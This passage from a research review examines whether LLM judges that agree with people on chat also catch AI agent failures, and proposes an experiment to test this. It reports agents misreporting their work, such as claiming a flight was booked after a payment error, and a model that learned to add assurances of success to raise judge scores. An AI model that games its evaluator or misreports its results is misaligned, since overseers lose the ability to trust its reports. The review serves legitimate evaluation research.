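Judges of phone agents can make a similar mistake with pictures. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) collected 931 runs across 68 Android apps, and two to four people labelled each run as a success or failure. The team then tested 30 judges, combining six judging methods with five models. Accuracy ranged from 76% to 91%, and recall on failures, calculated from the published rates, ranged from 60% to 94%. The most accurate judge caught 85% of failed runs and wrongly flagged 4% of successful ones.

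To find out why judges fail, the team looked at runs that at least four of five existing methods misjudged when using the same model. There were 48 such runs for GPT-5-mini and 78 for Qwen2.5-VL, an open model.

| Cause of the error | GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|
| **False passes** | | |
| The screen looked right, but the task wasn't done | 8 | 17 |
| The agent ignored a condition, such as "nearest" | 5 | 27 |
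| The agent did only part of the task | 5 | 27 |
| **False rejections** | | |
| The judge relied too much on the last screenshot | 12 | 1 |
| The judge expected a different end state | 9 | 4 |
| The change didn't show on any screen | 7 | 1 |
| No screenshot confirmed a necessary step | 2 | 1 |

In one false pass, a user asked for the cheapest flight from Hong Kong to London on a certain date. The agent reached a page of results for the right route and date but never identified the cheapest flight. The judges saw a page that looked right and accepted the run. In another false pass, the agent typed a note with the correct name and text but didn't save it.

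The judges also rejected some successful runs. One agent created a folder as requested and then moved to another screen, and the judges looked at the last screenshot and decided that the folder didn't exist. Making the judge demand more visible proof would reduce false passes but probably cause more errors like this.

With the same methods, Qwen2.5-VL tended to pass failed runs, while GPT-5-mini tended to reject successful ones. But Qwen2.5-VL also passed 17 of the 18 failed runs that GPT-5-mini passed, so some failures are hard for both to detect.

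The table doesn't list false claims by the agent as a cause, but the team chose the categories in advance, so false claims may still have had an effect. In a more informative test, the team gave a simple judge three screenshots from each run, with or without the agent's reasoning, which is where an agent would say that a step had worked. Adding the reasoning raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy from 87.1% to 88.8% and left Qwen2.5-VL's at 83.8%. If agents' statements about their own work mostly misled judges, accuracy should have fallen. However, the team reports only accuracy for this test, so a fall in false alarms could hide a rise in false passes.

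Surface cues may matter more once developers train agents on a judge's verdicts, because training rewards whatever the judge accepts. Yang and colleagues cite a case in which a model trained to simulate an agent's environment learned to add assurances of success to its output. Its judge scores rose, but its accuracy didn't. Wang and colleagues trained a phone agent with different sources of reward. Its best success rate on the easier tasks was 55% when a rule-checking program provided the reward and 40% to 45% when LLM judges did.

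### Rewriting the rubric

If judges give too much credit for a convincing story, a better rubric might direct them to the evidence. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, present a method called RubricForge that writes such a rubric automatically. It needs a set of runs whose outcomes are known, and works as follows:

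1. The judge starts with a general rubric and grades a small batch of runs.
2. The method collects the runs it got wrong, along with their true outcomes.
3. A model reads these mistakes and rewrites the rubric to describe visible signs of success or failure, such as a tool error or an order that the agent never looked up.
4. The new rubric joins the pool of candidates if it does at least as well as the best one so far on a separate set of runs.
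5. After about 200 gradings, the method keeps the best rubric and uses it unchanged on new runs.

The judge's model stays the same throughout, and the final rubric is ordinary text that a developer can read and edit. The rubric for tau-bench had five criteria, one of which required the agent to have fulfilled the request with the user's explicit confirmation.

The team tested both rubrics on 62 new tau-bench runs, 52 of which had failed. The judge passed 9 of the failed runs with the general rubric and 6 with the new one. That is a third fewer, although the paper describes it as "roughly half as often". In one of the three additional failures caught, the agent said it had booked a flight although the booking tool had returned a payment error. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, false passes fell only from 23 to 22 of 47.

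With either rubric, the judge rejected 8 of the 10 successful runs on tau-bench. The new rubric therefore caused no additional false rejections, but only two more were possible. With the new rubric, the judge accepted 8 runs, 6 of which had failed. Its AUROC was 0.485, so it still couldn't tell successful runs from failed ones.

The improvement could also be luck. The judge went from passing 11 runs, 9 of them failures, to passing 8. If it had dropped three of the 11 at random, all three would have been failures about half the time. On WebShop, the new rubric ranked runs slightly better, but the average error of its scores was higher, at 0.34 compared with 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1.

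The test used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, as both agent and judge, so a stronger judge might use the same rubric better. Learning from known mistakes is reasonable, but how a developer uses the labelled runs seems to matter. When Quinn and colleagues put four labelled examples in the judge's prompt instead of rewriting the rubric, false passes on tau-bench rose from 9 to 17.

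## What experiment would settle the question

To settle the question, someone would have to rank the same LLM judges by how well they agree with people about chat and by how many agent failures they catch, then compare the two rankings. A brief search found no study that reports this comparison for whole agent runs, but a few studies cover part of it.

### The closest studies

*ToolRM* (Agarwal, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judges can recognise a correct tool call. Its benchmark, FC-RewardBench, has 1,500 requests, each with a list of tools, a correct call and an incorrect one. Many of the errors are small, such as entering five players instead of six. The team tested six LLM judges and eight reward models, which are trained to score outputs and then used to train other models. The reward models were chosen for their high scores on RewardBench, a test of preferences about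 chat, reasoning and safety. All six LLM judges chose the correct call more than 80% of the time, but most of the reward models did worse.

A high RewardBench score therefore doesn't guarantee a high score on tool calls. But the study can't show how closely the two scores are related, because it left out reward models that score poorly on RewardBench, and those might have done even worse on tool calls. Judging one call is also much simpler than judging an agent run.

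*Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on whole agent runs. Its benchmark, Plan-RewardBench, has 1,171 pairs of runs on the same task with the same tools, and the judge picks the better run in each pair. The best of 21 judges was right 70% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. Judges tended to prefer agents that made unnecessary tool calls over agents that simply answered. Judges also gave credit to agents that repeated a failed call without changing anything.

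The best judge depended on the kind of run. GPT-5 had the highest score on runs that tested whether an agent refused harmful requests properly (85%), but scored only 46% on hard multi-turn planning tasks. Across the 12 general-purpose LLM judges, the rank correlation between these two scores works out to about −0.3. A rank correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. With so few judges, the 95% interval is about −0.7 to 0.3, so the two skills may be unrelated. If skill at judging one kind of agent run doesn't predict skill at judging another, a chat score could also predict some kinds of agent failure but not others.

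*IF-RewardBench* (2026) tests how well general-purpose models judge whether a reply meets each requirement in its instructions, and how well they rank several replies by quality. This separates finding faults from stating preferences, but only for single replies, not for agents.

Wang and colleagues tested 30 judges on runs by phone agents. For each judge, they measured F1, which combines precision and recall, and how closely the judge's ranking of the agents matched the human ranking. Judges with a higher F1 ranked the agents better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.92). Precision alone didn't predict how well a judge ranked the agents. Both measures came from agent runs, so the missing experiment would calculate the same kind of correlation across judges, but between their agreement with human raters on chat and their recall on agent failures.

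### Four tests for the same judges

Moving from chat ratings to agent failures changes both the question the judge answers and the material it evaluates, so the experiment should give every judge four tests, one for each combination of question and material. For the shop with the refund agent, the tests might look like this.

| | Single replies | Agent runs |
|---|---|---|
| **Preference** | Which of two answers about the returns policy is better? | Which of two agents handled the refund better? |
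| **Fault detection** | Does this answer get the policy wrong? | Did this agent fail, for example by skipping the eligibility check? |

An experiment that tested judges only on chat preferences and agent failures could show that performance on one predicts performance on the other poorly, but it couldn't explain why. The other two tests help locate the cause. If the ranking of the judges changes when they look for faults in single replies, the switch from stating preferences to finding faults is at least partly responsible. If it changes when they state preferences about agent runs, the switch from chat replies to agent runs contributes.

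The experiment only works if everything else stays the same. The chat replies and agent runs should come from the same company and concern the same rules. Each judge should keep the same model and settings throughout, and its prompts should differ only in the question and the material. An upgraded model should count as a new judge, since upgrading to GPT-5.2 reversed the ranking of two judges of web agents. The judges should also receive every step of the agent runs, because they can't detect a fault that is missing from their input.

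To state a preference between two agent runs, the judge has to read both at once. On Plan-RewardBench, LLM judges became much less accurate when the input exceeded 32,000 tokens, and several did worse than guessing. Researchers could shorten the input by having the judge score each run separately and then comparing the scores.

### What each view predicts

If the optimistic view is right, the judges should rank similarly on all four tests. Those that agree well with human raters on chat should also have high recall on agent failures, because both tasks would depend on the same general ability.

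If agreement with human raters on chat hides missed failures, even the judges with the highest agreement should have low recall on failures. Their recall should already be low when they look for faults in single replies instead of judging preferences, before they are tested on agents.

If developers must validate a judge in each setting, the results should differ between kinds of agent. Chat agreement might predict recall well for web agents but badly for support agents, and a judge's recall on web agents would be a poor guide to its recall on support agents. Testing this requires at least two kinds of agent, preferably more, because an experiment with only one can't show whether its result carries over to others.

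Including several kinds of agent would also show whether developers with no labelled runs should choose a judge by its chat agreement or by its recall on another kind of agent. Suppose that, across judges, recall on support agents has a correlation of 0.5 with chat agreement and 0.9 with recall on web agents. A support-agent developer should then choose a judge by its recall on web agents. If both correlations are 0.5, recall on web agents is no better a guide than chat agreement.

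The results could partly support both views. The judges that agree most with human raters on chat could also detect the most agent failures, even if the best of them misses half. Chat scores would then help in choosing a judge, as the optimists claim, but the critics would be right that a high score doesn't make a judge safe to rely on.

### Comparing recall at the same false-alarm rate

The main result would be the rank correlation, across judges, between chat agreement and recall on agent failures. The researchers would have to compare recall at the same false-alarm rate, because a judge can catch every failure by flagging every run. Llama 3.1 8B came close to doing so on the simulated support desk. The calculation could go like this:

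1. Each judge gives every run a score for how suspect it looks.
2. The researchers find the cut-off at which each judge flags 5% of the sound runs.
3. They apply that cut-off to new runs and measure the share of failures that the judge flags.
4. They rank the judges by this recall and by their chat agreement, then calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

Some judges give only a pass or fail, so researchers can't adjust their cut-off. *SeekJudge* instead adjusted its own judge's cut-off until the false-positive rate matched a rival's. At the false-positive rate of one rival, CUAJudge, its judge had 70% recall, compared with CUAJudge's 54%. This method works whether a study aims to detect success or failure.

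Even a perfect rank correlation wouldn't let a developer predict a judge's recall from its chat agreement. Suppose three judges agree with human raters on chat 80%, 83% and 85% of the time. The rank correlation would be 1 whether their recall on agent failures was 20%, 40% and 60% or 80%, 88% and 95%. A developer could use the chat scores to pick the best of the three, but would still have to test it on agent failures to learn how many it misses.

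The correlation also depends on which judges are tested. Very weak models do badly at everything, so including a few would raise the correlation. Developers mostly choose among strong models, so the researchers should also report the correlation for those alone. But strong judges have similar chat scores. The 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested on MT-Bench all scored between 79% and 85%. With 1,000 comparisons, a score of 82% has a margin of error of about 2.4 points, so chance could easily change the order of judges that close together.

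Noise of this kind makes the correlation look weaker than it is:

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability of chat scores × reliability of recall)

Reliability here means the share of the variance in judges' scores that reflects real differences between them. Suppose the chat scores have a standard deviation of 2 points across judges, and each score has a standard error of 1.2 points. Their reliability is 1 − 1.2²/2² = 0.64. If the recall figures have a reliability of 0.97, a true correlation of 0.6 would be measured as about 0.47. The researchers might conclude that chat skill carries over poorly, even though a chat test that was too small had lowered the measured correlation.

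### How many judges and how many runs

The precision of the correlation depends mainly on the number of judges. The usual way to get an approximate 95% interval for a correlation r from n judges is to convert it to

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

then add and subtract 1.96/√(n − 3) and convert the two ends back. With 12 judges and a correlation of 0.6, the interval runs from 0.04 to 0.87. That result would fit almost no relationship as well as a very strong one.

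| Judges | Correlation of 0.2 | Correlation of 0.6 | Correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | −0.42 to 0.69 | 0.04 to 0.87 | 0.42 to 0.94 |
| 30 | −0.17 to 0.52 | 0.31 to 0.79 | 0.62 to 0.90 |
| 50 | −0.08 to 0.45 | 0.39 to 0.75 | 0.67 to 0.88 |

With 12 judges, the confidence intervals for a weak correlation of 0.2 and a strong one of 0.8 overlap, but with 30 they don't. Intervals for rank correlations are a little wider. The formula also assumes that the judges are independent, so ten prompts for the same model don't count as ten judges. The 30 judges in the study of phone agents came from only five models, so they provide less information than 30 unrelated judges would.

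The precision of each judge's recall depends on the number of failed runs. To estimate a recall near 50% to within 5 points, with 95% confidence, researchers need

1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 385 failed runs

If the agent fails 5% of the time, researchers would have to collect about 7,700 runs to get about 385 failures. People would need nearly 1,300 hours to review all the runs at ten minutes each.

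Reviewers could save time by using a program to flag suspicious runs, but they would still have to review some of the unflagged runs. Suppose the program flags 600 of the 7,700 runs, 300 of which are real failures, and the other 7,100 runs contain 85 more failures. If people review only the flagged runs, a judge that catches those 300 failures and none of the other 85 will appear to have 100% recall, when its true recall is 78%.

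Reviewing a random tenth of the other runs would correct this. People would then review 1,310 runs in total and find eight or nine failures in the random tenth, each counted as ten. With so few failures, the judge's estimated recall could be anywhere from about 68% to 91%. A larger random sample would narrow that range.

In the rubric test by Quinn and colleagues, the new rubric's advantage on tau-bench came from only three runs, too few to settle which rubric is better. If the two rubrics were equally good, all three runs would favour the same one a quarter of the time (2 × 0.5³). It would take six runs, all favouring the same rubric, to bring that chance below 5%.

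### Who decides that a run failed

A recall figure is only as reliable as the reference labels used to compute it. Those labels can come from reviewers, programs or planted faults, and each source misses some failures.

People miss faults for some of the same reasons that judges do. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, the two annotators at first disagreed about the outcome of roughly a fifth of the 106 outside runs. One later said they had given too much credit to work that looked mostly correct. In a task about UPS drop-off points, this annotator had accepted the agent's list of services because they sounded like normal UPS services, but none appeared in the screenshots. The annotators agreed less about how well the agent had carried out the task (kappa 0.45) than about whether it had succeeded (0.57), so expert labels may be less reliable for bad procedure than for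 bad outcomes.

A program that checks the final state of a database doesn't get tired or make charitable assumptions, but it can't see how the agent got there. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, measured how much this matters on tau-bench. They took runs by three agents that the benchmark had counted as successes and had GPT-5 check six things in each:

- whether the agent followed the company's rules
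- whether it described those rules correctly
- whether it did what it said it had done
- whether it reported data such as prices accurately
- whether it respected the user's wishes
- whether it answered the user's questions

A run still counted as a success only if it passed all six. The table shows the success rates before and after applying this rule, and the share of successes it removed.

| Agent and task | Benchmark's success rate | After the six checks | Successes removed |
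|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, shop | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, shop | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, shop | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

In the shop, Mistral-Large-3 ranked above Kimi-K2-Thinking before the checks and below it afterwards.

These figures come from an LLM judge, which makes them awkward as reference labels for an experiment about LLM judges. The judge saw the policy and the benchmark's information about the correct outcome, advantages that a judge of live runs would lack. Cao and colleagues reviewed by hand all 131 airline successes that it had rejected, and confirmed about 94% to 95% of the rejections for each agent. But they checked only violations that the judge had reported, so the number it missed is unknown. GPT-5 was also one of the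 three agents, and it came out best.

The six checks also treat every violation alike. A run no longer counts as a success if the agent breaks a rule or merely misstates one. Researchers running the four-test experiment would have to decide in advance which violations count as failures, because a judge may be much better at catching one kind than another.

Other studies have also found rule violations in successful runs, though the rates vary widely. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents that act on behalf of patients. The agents reached every required outcome in 921 of 1,974 runs, but broke at least one procedural rule in 254 of those 921 (28%). Most of the permission failures involved the patient's consent. Claude Opus 5 completed the most cases but broke a rule in 36% of them, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Terra. In *Willful Disobedience* (2026), a tool called AgentPex found violations in 48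 of 58 perfect-scoring tau2-bench runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Much of the variation between studies probably comes from how strict their rules are.

Advani points out that the failures Cao and colleagues found cannot overlap with the false successes in the previous section. A false success ends in the wrong state, and the runs Cao and colleagues examined all ended in the right one. A state check therefore catches Advani's false successes but misses all the failures Cao and colleagues found. It would also miss the refund agent's skipped check if the customer turned out to be eligible.

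A run can also pass a state check by accident. Cao and colleagues found runs in which the simulated customer confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never carried out the action. The benchmark still counted some of these runs as successes.

### Checking the steps with a program

Programs can also check the sequence of steps. *MANTRA* (2026) generates such checks for 285 tasks. When six models attempted each task five times, they failed 10,895 of the checks. Weaker models often changed something before looking anything up. A similar rule could detect, without a reviewer or LLM judge, that the refund agent paid before checking eligibility.

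Rules like these work best when a procedure has a fixed order, and they are much less useful for judging what the agent wrote. *CXBench* (2026), which tests customer-service agents in regulated industries, therefore uses a program to check the order of the steps and whether the agent was authorized to take them, and a language model to judge questions of meaning. In an experiment that tests LLM judges, people should judge those questions instead.

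Planted faults like those in Mohammadi's study have exact labels, and each faulty run can be compared with its fault-free original. He notes that software testers have planted known defects for half a century and still debate whether these can stand in for real ones. The same doubt applies to planted agent faults, since his step-checking judge caught planted cases of an agent stopping early far more often than natural ones.

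| Source of the label | Detects well | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Expert review | Bad procedure, side effects, false statements | Small faults in runs that look careful |
| Check of the final state | Wrong or missing changes to the data | Bad procedure that leaves the data correct |
| Rules about the steps | Skipped steps, steps in the wrong order | Anything the rules don't mention |
| Planted faults | The exact fault and its location | Kinds of failure the researchers didn't think of |

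### Why wrong labels hurt good judges most

If reviewers miss a failure and label the run as sound, a judge that catches it is scored as raising a false alarm. This can badly distort the judge's recall when researchers measure it at a fixed false-alarm rate.

Suppose 500 of 1,000 runs failed, but the reviewers noticed only 400 of the failures. The other 100 are among the 600 runs labelled sound. A perfect judge would rate all 500 failures as more suspect than any run that succeeded. But at a false-alarm rate of 5%, it can flag only 30 of the 600 runs labelled sound. If its ratings don't differ between noticed and unnoticed failures, it will reach that limit after flagging about 30% of all failures, so its measured recall would be about 30% even though it made no mistakes.

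A judge that missed the same 100 failures as the reviewers would avoid this penalty and could have a measured recall of 100%. This is the main danger in using LLM judges to produce the labels, because the judges being tested may miss the same failures. Plan-RewardBench runs this risk because it used a panel of three LLM judges to score its runs and kept only the pairs on which a further LLM check agreed with the panel. Two people also compared the runs in 291 of the pairs, and their agreement with each other ranged from a kappa of 0.71 to 0.86 depending on the kind of task. But their agreement with each other doesn't show how often the panel was right.

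### Combining the labels

The experiment should use all four sources, in an order that keeps the judges from influencing the labels too early:

1. Programs check the final state and the sequence of steps in every run.
2. Two experts independently review the flagged runs and a random sample of the rest. They see the company's rules and the changes to the database, but no judge's verdict.
3. The experts then see any problem that a program, a judge or the other expert reported. A third expert settles the remaining disagreements.
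4. The judges also assess planted faults and their sound originals, as a separate test.

The researchers should keep the experts' labels from before and after the third step, because people may accept a confident explanation even when it is wrong. They could measure how often this happens by including some convincing explanations of faults that don't exist. If the experts often accept those, the later labels are unreliable.

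Two independent reviewers also make it possible to estimate how many failures both missed. If one finds *a* failures, the other finds *b*, and *m* are found by both, the estimated total is *a* × *b* / *m*. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. In *Catching One in Five*, one annotator found defects in 15 conversations and the other in 9, including 8 that both found. The estimate is 15 × 9 / 8, or about 17, one more than the 16 they found between them. The method assumes that one reviewer's chance of noticing a failure doesn't depend on whether the other noticed it. Some failures are hard for everyone to notice, so the true number is probably higher.

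The researchers should report recall separately for outcome failures, procedural failures and planted faults, because a single figure would depend on how many of each the experiment included. For example, a judge's agreement with human raters on chat might predict how well it detects wrong refunds but not how well it detects skipped checks.
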